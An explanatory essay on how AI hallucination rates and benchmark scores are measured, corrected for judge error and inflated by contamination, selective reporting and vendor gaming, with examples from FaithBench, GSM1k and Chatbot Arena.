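Researchers measure how often an automatic judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with those of human readers. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *FaithBench*, using summaries by ten models from Vectara's old leaderboard. They selected articles on which five popular automatic judges, including an open version of HHEM, disagreed most often. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, then marked the unsupported passages in 660 summaries of 66 articles.

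The annotators could label a passage as unwanted, benign or questionable. A benign hallucination adds something that isn't in the article but a reader would accept, such as common knowledge. The questionable label was for passages on which reasonable people might disagree.

The experts often disagreed at first. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When annotators worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.75 for the clear categories (unwanted hallucinations and fully consistent summaries), but it was only 0.58 when questionable cases had their own category. A hallucination rate therefore depends partly on how strict the reader is, and no judge model can agree with people more consistently than they agree with each other.

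The automatic judges did little better than guessing. Bao and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which random guessing gets 50%. GPT-4 Turbo did best with 57.7%, while HHEM-2.1 got 55.7% and its open version 51.4%. The judges would do better on ordinary articles, because the researchers deliberately chose articles on which judges disagreed, and they used several of the tested judges to make that selection.

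The human labels also allow a rough check on the leaderboard. Annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries of the hard articles, or about 25 summaries. Those articles came from the leaderboard's set of roughly 1,000. Even if GPT-4o had summarized every other article without hallucinating, its rate on the whole set would have been about 2.5%, yet Vectara's August 2025 list gave it 1.5%. The comparison is inexact because one annotator's objection was enough to label a hallucination unwanted, but it suggests that the judge missed a substantial share of the errors in at least one strong model's summaries.

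Tamber and colleagues developed a better judge, FaithJudge. They give OpenAI's o3-mini, a general-purpose language model, human annotations of other summaries of the same article before it scores a new one. In their test, they gave the judge nine annotated summaries and had it assess the tenth. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for the best judge without such examples. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81% sensitivity) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (87% specificity).

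The 84% covers only the clear cases, because Tamber and colleagues left out 151 summaries, a fifth of the total, that the annotators had labeled benign or questionable. FaithJudge flagged 72 of these, nearly half. FaithJudge also needs human annotations for each article, so a hospital would have to pay people to annotate summaries of new patient letters before using it on those letters.

A better judge also changes the ranking. When all three kinds of hallucination count, Vectara's leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 pairs among ten models differently from the human annotators, while FaithJudge ordered six differently. Bao and colleagues had earlier found that the leaderboard's order generally matched their annotators', so the size of the discrepancy seems to depend on the versions of the labels and the judge.

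FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, uses several models to judge answers to requests about long documents. The original version used three judges from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to limit the effect of any judge favoring its own output. The benchmark also disqualifies responses that don't fulfill the user's request, so a model gains nothing by being evasive. Tamber and colleagues tried combining judges on the FaithBench summaries and found that o3-mini alone did better, though combinations helped on some other data. They saw little sign of favoritism in a small comparison, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as judge, ranked o3-mini slightly ahead of itself.

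The commercial HHEM has also improved, according to Vectara's own tests. On summaries from RAGTruth, a public dataset with human labels, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinations at every document length tested, while the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, never caught more than 37.7%. This gap matters because Vectara's accounts conflict on which version produced the old leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues say it used the open version, while the August 2025 project page names the commercial one.

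### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The judge flags two kinds of summaries: bad ones that it catches, and good ones that it mistakes for bad. So the rate it reports is, on average:

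observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would overstate the hallucination rate of a model that hallucinates in 3% of its summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, 30 would contain hallucinations, and the judge would flag 24 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 970, or 48.5 on average. The reported rate would therefore be 7.25%, more than twice the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged summaries would contain no hallucinations.

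Good summaries far outnumber bad ones here, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are real errors. With a worse model, missed errors matter more. Lee and colleagues show that false alarms and missed errors cancel out at one true hallucination rate, which is 20% for this judge. The judge makes models below that rate look worse than they are and models above it look better, so it understates the difference between good and bad models.

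Now take the 0.7% near the top of the old leaderboard. The judge in the example could not have produced it, since it would flag about 5% of summaries even if all of them were perfect. Putting 0.7% into the formula gives a true rate of minus 5.7%, which is impossible. For a judge that does better than chance, a reported rate of 0.7% is possible only if its specificity on those documents is at least 99.3%. (With only seven flagged summaries in 1,000, luck could account for a specificity as low as about 98.6%.)

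A specificity that high doesn't show that the 0.7% is right, because specificity doesn't measure missed hallucinations. If the judge never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the hallucinations, the true rate is 1.4%. If it catches 37.7%, the open HHEM's best result on RAGTruth summaries, the true rate is 1.9%. If its specificity were exactly 99.3%, all of the flagged summaries would be false alarms and the true rate would be zero.

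The problem is worst when a judge finds no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges that monitor customer-facing AI agents, where the judge caught only about 20% of known types of error. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels. A judge that never flags anything would report 0% however many errors the system made.

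Vectara has published enough about HHEM-2.3 for a rough correction of the new leaderboard. It tested the judge on summaries of city council meetings from a dataset called TofuEval. On the shorter transcripts, the sensitivity was 58.6% and the balanced accuracy 77.9%, which implies a specificity of 97.2%. On the longer ones, the sensitivity was 73.2% and the balanced accuracy 86%, implying a specificity of 98.8%. If the judge did equally well on the leaderboard's articles, the launch rates of two Google models would change as follows:

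| Error rates borrowed from | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (reported 3.3%) | Gemini 3 Pro (reported 13.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter transcripts | about 1% | about 19% |
| Longer transcripts | about 3% | about 17% |

The ranking of the two models stays the same, and the gap between them grows. But the better model's true rate could be anywhere between 1% and 3%, depending on which set of transcripts the tester draws on, and neither set resembles a medical article or a chip manual. Someone declaring an accuracy level to a regulator couldn't responsibly choose between those figures without human labels on the relevant documents.

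The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every model, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. This assumption could easily fail if, for example, one model copies sentences from the article while another paraphrases freely. The judge might be worse at matching paraphrases to their source. The paraphrasing model would then get more false alarms, and its corrected rate would be too high.

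The same paper warns that the formula becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the denominator is 0.10, so a chance fluctuation of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. Most judges in the FaithBench test were about this weak or weaker on those hard summaries.

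Another method, PPI++, does not assume judge invariance. People label a sample of one model's outputs, and the tester adjusts the human result using the difference between the judge's scores on that sample and on the full test. Each new model needs new labels. Lee and colleagues also show that methods of this type can be biased if the labeled sample differs from the full test, for instance by containing easier documents. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works despite such a difference, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

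Either way, the tester needs people to read and label summaries. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labeled cases narrowed the uncertainty to ten percentage points, which is far too wide to tell a 1% rate from a 3% one. Vectara's published method does not correct the judge's counts, so the leaderboard's percentages are calculated from the raw counts.

### A second "hallucination rate"

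AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, also produces a figure called a hallucination rate. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. The model gets no documents to work from and can decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

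This rate therefore excludes correct answers. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets nine wrong and declines one. Its hallucination rate is 90%, because it gave a wrong answer to nine of the ten questions it didn't get right. A second model gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60. Its rate is 25%, although it gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

The two tests also treat refusals differently. Vectara's leaderboard leaves an article out of the calculation if the model refuses to summarize it. On AA-Omniscience, declining to answer lowers the hallucination rate, because a question the model couldn't answer correctly then counts as one on which it didn't hallucinate.

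Hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, Vectara gave it a rate of 13.6%, and Artificial Analysis gave it 88% on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. The model answered a little over half of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, more than any other model at the time, and roughly 40% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was 88% because it seldom declined to answer the questions it could not get right.

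A vendor could print either kind of rate in a brochure under the same name. Without knowing the task and the denominator, a buyer can't tell what a "4% hallucination rate" means.

### From the leaderboard to a clinic or a law firm

Neither test measures the product that a clinic or law firm buys. A legal research tool, for example, also has to find the right documents. Suppose it finds the right ruling 90% of the time and its model then summarizes the ruling faithfully 97% of the time. If the two steps fail independently, and a wrong ruling always leads to a wrong answer, customers get a wrong answer about 13% of the time, while the vendor can truthfully advertise a 3% hallucination rate for the model. Switching to a model with a 1% rate would only reduce the tool's error rate to about 11%.

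A judge model like HHEM would pass most of those wrong answers, because each is a faithful summary of the wrong ruling. It would also pass most summaries that a clinic's tool made from an outdated medication list or from the file of another patient with the same name.

The AA-Omniscience rate is relevant to a different failure, in which the search finds nothing useful and the model answers from its training instead. A model that seldom declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge is more dangerous in that case. But the vendor may have instructed the model to answer only from documents, or added software that blocks answers without a citation. A test of the bare model with no documents can't measure how well those safeguards work.

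The number of errors that reach patients also depends on how carefully staff check the summaries. A nurse who rewrites every summary catches errors that a doctor skimming 40 of them in a morning will miss.

The leaderboard is still useful for shortlisting models. A firm that works with long contracts has reason to be wary of a model that scores 13.6% on long documents when another scores 3.3%, because a gap that large is unlikely to come from the judge alone. The firm would then have to test the finished product on its own contracts.

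### Who quotes these rates

Vendors use leaderboard results to reassure customers. *Vectara*, a testimonial on Intel's website, celebrates a leaderboard result for Intel's Neural-Chat-7B model and links it to trends "crucial for broader enterprise adoption of generative AI". Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* reproduces Vectara's table and tells readers that with a low hallucination rate, "users can trust the information presented by the RAG application". The rate can't justify that much trust, because it describes the model's summaries and not the search that supplies the documents.

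The figures also reach professional buyers through the trade press. eDiscovery Today, a blog for people who handle electronic evidence in lawsuits, introduced the leaderboard to its readers in *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024). The post linked to the technical description of the judge, joking "don't ask me to explain it". It explained the 0-to-1 scale correctly, but a law firm would also need the judge's error rates to know how far to rely on the results.

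Public cases of a regulator or buyer accepting a leaderboard rate as proof of compliance are hard to find, perhaps partly because buyers seldom publish their reasons for choosing a product. The best-known enforcement case about a hallucination rate concerned a figure that Pieces Technologies had calculated for its own product.

The closest thing to official recognition of the HHEM score is its listing in the OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, as a metric relevant to robustness and transparency. The entry includes a disclaimer that neither the OECD nor its member countries have vetted or endorsed the catalogue's tools. A vendor could truthfully write in a bid that its hallucination metric appears in an OECD catalogue, and a purchasing officer would have to look up the entry to find the disclaimer.

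## Why a score loses meaning when decisions depend on it

Goodhart's law is not peculiar to AI benchmarks. Economists have studied the same problem in teachers, borrowers and websites. A simple model covers most of it:

reported score = true quality + effort spent on the test alone + noise

Effort spent on the test alone is work that raises the score without improving the product for its users, such as training on the test questions. Noise is mostly luck in which questions the test contains.

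Suppose vendor A's product is 90% accurate and vendor B's is 85% accurate, but B's engineers could add eight points to its score by tuning the product to the benchmark. While only researchers read the results, B doesn't do this, and the scores rank the two products correctly. Once a contract depends on the score, B tunes its product, reports 93%, and wins the contract, even though A's product is still more accurate.

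Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, calculate how much information a buyer loses this way. Their model leaves out noise and makes a vendor's score inflation proportional to both its gaming ability and the weight the buyer's decision puts on the score. With zero weight, no vendor games and the score reflects quality exactly. In their main example, quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally across vendors, so the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + weight²). It falls to 0.71 when the buyer takes scores at face value, a weight of 1.

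A score loses meaning because vendors differ in their ability to game it. If every vendor inflated its score by five points, the ranking would stay the same, and a buyer who knew about the inflation could subtract it. But a legal minimum of 95% would still admit products that were only 90% accurate.

A buyer who keeps re-estimating the link between score and quality as vendors adapt ends up giving the score a weight of about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that the buyer would do better by committing in advance to a weight of about 0.59, because vendors would then have less to gain from gaming the score. By their formula, this lowers the average squared error from 0.32 to 0.29, on a scale where ignoring the score gives an error of 1. Taking the score at face value also gives an error of 1, even if the buyer corrects for the average inflation.

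One buyer among hundreds can't change vendors' incentives much by relying less on scores, and would make worse choices than its competitors in the meantime. *Muddled Information* (2019), a companion paper by the same two economists, finds that showing results to more observers can make those results less informative for the existing ones. A regulator that began to accept a leaderboard rate could therefore make it less informative for the engineers who were already using it to choose models.

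### Luck, extremes and deliberate gaming

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms that need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls the simplest one regressional. If a score is quality plus random error, the top scorer is probably both good and lucky, so its quality tends to be lower than its score suggests. This happens with any imperfect measure, even if nobody cheats.

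A buyer can correct a score for random error if the typical size of the error is known. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the correlation between score and quality as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. If ε² is a quarter, the correlation is 0.89. When quality and error are normally distributed, the square of the correlation, 0.8, is the share of a high scorer's lead over the average that is likely to be real. A model that scores 90% when the average is 80% therefore probably has a true accuracy of about 88%. The correction fails if a few errors are enormous. The paper proves that selecting for the highest scores can then lower quality, because the models with the largest errors fill the top of the ranking.

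In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks quality over the ordinary range but not outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. A vendor that cuts its hallucination rate from 10% to 3% has probably built a better summarizer, but a cut from 1% to 0.2% might come mostly from writing less. Data from earlier products can't settle this because none had such a low rate, so somebody has to check again whether the summaries are useful.

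A regulator can also break the link between a measure and the quality it indicates by acting on the measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. For example, careful vendors may tend to write long test reports. If a regulator then requires 100 pages from everyone, length no longer indicates care.

Deliberate gaming is the adversarial form of this problem. The traditional example, which may not be true, is that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Statistical corrections are less useful here because the vendor chooses the size of the error. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a multi-task benchmark as an election in which the tasks vote for models, and analyzes how many tasks a vendor must train on to put its model first. In the worst case, no efficient method can find the smallest set of tasks that would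 work. This offers little protection, because a vendor can train on more tasks than necessary, and a vendor facing a fixed pass mark doesn't need to outrank other models.

Whether vendors train on test items also depends on what their rivals do. An appendix to *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French-English language models, describes a game in which developers gain by contaminating their training data more than their rivals do, but contamination also weakens their models' general ability and risks detection. Depending on how large these drawbacks are, either nobody contaminates or everyone does so to the same degree. In the second case, nobody gains an advantage, but all the published scores are too high.

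### Work that the test leaves out

A vendor can also raise its score honestly at the expense of something the test doesn't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the exam.

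In the model, a worker divides attention between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. If the measured task has no measurement error, the best reward per unit of it is:

reward = value of measured task − (value of unmeasured task × crowding out)

Crowding out is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose the buyer of a summarizing tool can measure hallucinations but not omissions, and a unit of work on avoiding either is worth 1. If each unit of work on hallucinations displaces half a unit of work on omissions, the reward for work on hallucinations should be 0.5. If omissions matter three times as much, the reward should be minus 0.5, so the buyer would do better to discourage work on hallucinations. Crowding out is negative if the two kinds of work help each other. If each unit of work on hallucinations adds half a unit of work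 on omissions, and both are worth 1, the reward should rise to 1.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed payment with no bonus is best when the unmeasured task is essential and the two tasks compete fully for the worker's attention. Their example is a building contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. The result depends on the worker doing some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Many teachers would do so, but a software vendor would do it mainly to keep its customers, and a clinic may not notice that summaries leave out allergies until a patient is harmed.

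*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which vendors divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. A gap opened between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction when the benchmark weighted abilities differently than customers did and vendors also learned that spending aimed at the benchmark raised scores faster than spending aimed at customers. The simulation can't show how large the gap is in the real market.

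### Showing only the good results

In theory, buyers could force vendors to reveal their bad results by being suspicious of those that stay silent, a process economists call unraveling. If five vendors have true scores of 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 and none publishes, buyers assume each product scores the average, 85. The best vendor then publishes its score to stand out, which lowers the average of the rest to 82.5. The vendor with 90 now has a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst is silent.

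*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested in a laboratory whether people treat silence as bad news. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player had to guess the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. Players with the highest numbers nearly always revealed them, but some with middling numbers stayed silent. Silence earned them more because the guessers weren't suspicious enough of it. The guessers improved when they learned the true number after every round, but someone who buys one AI system every few years doesn't get that kind of feedback.

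A vendor with many test results can publish only the best ones. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave senders up to 50 pieces of genuine evidence and let them show at most one or three. Most senders showed the most favorable pieces, though a minority held back flattering evidence when the truth was bad. Receivers became more skeptical when senders had more evidence to choose from, but they were still too optimistic. They also knew how many pieces each sender had, whereas buyers of AI systems usually don't know how many results a vendor has.

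Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of results does little when they have many to choose from. A US agency that requests "benchmark scores" from the White House's optional list could have this problem, because a vendor with 50 results can comply by sending the best three. The agency would also need to know how many tests the vendor ran. A ban on selecting results would be hard to enforce because unreported tests leave little trace outside the company.

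### The best of ten

A vendor that tests several versions of a model and reports the top score is both selecting results and selecting on luck. Suppose ten versions all have a true accuracy of 75% and each is tested on 1,000 questions. The standard error, the typical amount by which luck shifts one score, is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top score should be about 77.1%.

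If the versions take the same test, an easy set of questions helps them all, and their errors are correlated. The expected inflation is then smaller:

| Versions tested | Expected inflation, independent errors | Expected inflation, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A difference of two percentage points can decide whether a product qualifies. If a contract requires 77% accuracy, a version with a true accuracy of 75% has roughly an 8% chance of passing. If the vendor tests ten such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is a little over half. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, let a small group of vendors test many variants privately and release only the best.

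*Photons = Tokens* (2026) approximates the gain from selection as growing with √(2 ln N), where N is the number of candidates. For ten versions this would give 2.9 points, which is too high because the approximation is meant for large N. The paper also separates the real part of the gain from luck. If true quality varies between versions about as much as luck does, the top scorer of ten will score about three points above the average, and half of that gain will be real. Picking the top scorer is therefore sensible, but quoting its winning score is misleading. The vendor could instead run the winner once on 1,000 new questions and report that result.

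A buyer who knows about the selection may even benefit from it. If the ten versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the buyer can correct the top score by subtracting 2.1 points. The corrected score is more precise than a single score because the top score of ten varies less (by about 0.8 points instead of 1.4). *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) proves that selection can make evidence more informative if the evaluator anticipates it and the noise is normal. This is consistent with the theory behind the experiment by Farina and colleagues, in which evidence comes in a limited set of grades. With limited grades, a sender with enough evidence will nearly always have some top grades to show, whatever the truth is.

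### "The Benchmark Ceiling"

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that regulators who rely on benchmark scores are relying on a signal that decays. Their equation is:

score = quality + bias + (noise ÷ validity)

Bias includes contamination and tuning to the test. Validity is the combined usefulness of the questions. A question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, and it becomes less useful as vendors learn to predict it. As models improve, more questions become too easy to distinguish between them, so validity falls. If validity halves, the noise doubles. The same score then carries less information about quality, even if the tester calculated it correctly.

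The argument is stronger for ranking the best models than for regulation. A regulator usually wants to know whether a product is good enough, and the most useful questions for that are those close to the pass mark. A test that is too easy to rank the leading models can therefore still work as a minimum requirement. For example, if every leading model can find a drug dose in a letter, a question about the dose can't rank those models, but a bad product could still fail it.

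The noise in the equation is also independent of quality, unlike the noise in an ordinary percentage score. On 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points at 75% accuracy but only 0.4 points at 98%. Near the top, real differences between models tend to shrink even faster than the noise, because no score can exceed 100%. The equation makes sense for a score rescaled to restore those differences, but regulators see the unscaled percentage.

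Esposito and Zhang's proof that scores become less precise holds bias fixed. This is a serious limitation because contamination increases bias too, and a longer test averages out noise but not bias. They also measure imprecision by variance, which doesn't change when everyone's scores are inflated by the same amount, although that inflation could lift every vendor over a legal minimum.

They also don't derive how much a vendor will game the test. They list its costs for genuine improvement, tuning to the test and influencing the test's design, but don't solve for how it would divide its spending among the three. They do show that the incentive to influence the design grows with the stakes. Frankel and Kartik's model adds the missing link between the stakes and score inflation.

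The data in the paper come from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. The pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that people who can write hard test questions are scarce, but it is not evidence that any regulator's test has lost its validity. The strongest part of the argument is that a regulator can't interpret a score without knowing how old the test is and how much of it vendors have seen.

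### When a gamed score still improves the product

Preparing for a test isn't always wasted effort. If the test consists of real hospital letters, a vendor that trains its model to summarize such letters may improve both the score and the product. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to work out how strongly a benchmark should reward each task. For a single task:

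weight = value × improvability ÷ (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Improvability is how much the score rises for a given expense, and risk aversion is how much the vendor dislikes an unpredictable result. A noisy test deserves less weight because vendors hesitate to invest in improvements that may not show up in the score. With value and improvability both at 1, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as risk aversion times noise rises from 0.25 to 1.

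Paying for a score should therefore raise quality if the changes that raise the score also help with the real task and carry over to documents that aren't on the test. It also has to be true that making those changes doesn't displace more valuable work that the test ignores, and that the noise is small enough for real improvements to show. These conditions are hard to meet. Haupt and colleagues compared a widely used collection of academic benchmarks with the preferences of 1,500 workers and found that the questions rarely involved activities where the workers wanted AI to improve. Workers' preferences are only one standard of value, though, and a test built for a particular hospital would probably do better.

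Vendors may also game benchmarks less than the theory allows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimize for particular benchmarks or report them selectively. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so the data could not rule out gaming.

Even when the reply is correct, it shows only that the score is a useful incentive, not that it proves compliance. Suppose a vendor trains on hospital letters and raises its test score from 90% to 96%, while its accuracy on a clinic's own letters rises from 90% to 93%. The clinic's patients are better off, but if the clinic needs 95% and accepts the test score as proof, it buys a product that doesn't meet its requirement.

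## Experiments that measure inflated scores

In the clinic example, only half of the vendor's six-point gain carried over to the clinic's own letters. Researchers can measure that kind of shortfall by giving a model a second, equally hard test that it can't have seen. They can also keep the model the same and change how they run the test. The best-documented experiments use math problems, chat and puzzle games, so their results may not apply to summaries of hospital letters.

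### A twin for a famous math test

GSM8k is a benchmark of grade-school math problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Its questions and answers are public, so later models may have been trained on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k with their scores on GSM1k, a new benchmark designed to resemble it. Human annotators wrote GSM1k's 1,205 problems without help from any language model. Scale AI, which employed the researchers and sells training data to AI developers, kept the problems private.

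Comparing scores on GSM8k and GSM1k works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. When annotators saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on data from before GSM8k existed, did about equally well on both tests.

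The worst models scored eight percentage points lower on the new test than on GSM8k. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did better on GSM8k, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. With tests of this size, a model that gets about 80% right could show a gap of three points by chance, so a pattern across a whole family is better evidence than any single model's gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorization, though the link was loose, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36.

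A model with a gap may still be able to do math. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Training data may also be contaminated even when there is no gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without one, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers.

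The test can't show intent either, because a vendor that deliberately trained on GSM8k could have the same gap as one that picked up the questions from the web by accident.

### Newer estimates of contamination

Writing a twin takes a lot of work, and Zhang and colleagues kept only 1,205 of their 2,108 draft problems. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead changed the numbers in GSM8k's own questions, which takes less work. The rate of logical errors rose by about six percentage points for Google's small Gemma 2 2B and four for Mistral 7B, but by only about one for GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. It fell by two points for two other small models. Contamination can't explain an improvement on altered questions, so an increase in errors of one or two points is weak evidence of contamination. This method can also miss contamination, because a model that has memorized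 the steps of a solution can reuse them with new numbers.

*DCR* (2025) gives a much more alarming figure for a Qwen 2.5 7B model. It estimates the model's contamination on GSM8k at 36.1% and cuts its score from 59.5% to 38%. The adjusted score is the original multiplied by one minus the contamination estimate:

59.5% × (1 − 0.361) = 38%

The 38% score comes from a formula, not from testing the model on new questions. The formula gives no credit for 36.1% of the model's successes, although the model could probably have solved some of those problems without having seen them. The altered-number test suggests a loss of about one point, while the formula subtracts more than 21. The test result is closer to what a buyer wants to know because it is based on the model's answers to changed questions.

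An earlier method, *ConStat* (2024), looks for models that do suspiciously well on one benchmark compared with related ones, using other models as a baseline. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model scored 64.7% on a science test, and *ConStat* estimated that 12.6 percentage points of that score were inflation, with a lower bound of 7.6. The method could also flag a model that really was better at that type of science question.

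Few figures are available for 2026 models. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the OpenAI model scored 100% on a security benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical items. The model may have memorized the historical cases, but the rebuilt test may also have been harder. Separating these explanations would require difficulty checks like those done for GSM1k.

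### Meta's second place on Chatbot Arena

A vendor can also submit a different model for testing than the one it releases. Chatbot Arena, which its operators later renamed LMArena and then Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which is better. In spring 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The released version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

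The operators published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the requests and answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the Llama 4 entry consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers in these, with frequent emoticons. The operators said in a statement, reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

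This was not a controlled experiment. The two versions may have differed in more than style, and nobody measured how many votes the emoticons alone added. The users who voted for the customized model did prefer its answers, at least on a quick reading.

The evidence on whether Meta intended to mislead is mixed. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the arena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled this one "Experimental". But it was not clear from the label that the ranked model differed from the downloadable one. Whatever Meta intended, a buyer who chose Maverick for its second place would have received a model that hadn't earned that ranking.

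### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted how many unreleased models each vendor had on the arena between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including the arena's separate leaderboard for images, and Google had ten. The researchers found no unreleased models from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these vendors.

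The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't tell from the count how much Meta gained, and they submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. On the arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes against the other model, and a 38-point lead means about 55%.

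In its published reply, Arena objects that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error. They do, since each margin was about 20 points, but with margins of that size, a vendor that submits two identical copies and publishes the higher score would gain about six points on average from luck alone. The 38-point difference is slightly more than luck would usually produce, so the higher-scoring version of the larger model was probably better. If so, choosing it was partly a sensible product decision.

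The two sides also disagree about how much a vendor could gain from testing many variants. In one place, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that its simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from 20. These figures can't both be right, because more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena says the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

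Arena's figure is plausible if luck is the only difference between the variants. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about six points, and the highest of 50 independent draws averages 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points. If the operators pool old and new votes, another 3,000 would roughly halve this inflation, but a vendor can advertise its launch-day score before those votes arrive.

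Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped the question of incentives. He argued that vendors have an incentive to game the arena if they can test dozens of models and leave the weaker scores unpublished. Arena replied in its longer statement that any vendor may submit variants, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that helping vendors find their best model is useful. It also planned to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived, if more than ten models had been in pre-release testing at once.

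None of this establishes that Meta chose its Llama 4 entry for its arena score, because a developer could try just as many versions for ordinary reasons.

### Same model, different software

The largest differences come from the software around a model, called a harness, which controls the model's input, tools and memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives September 2026 results for one model with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

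| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
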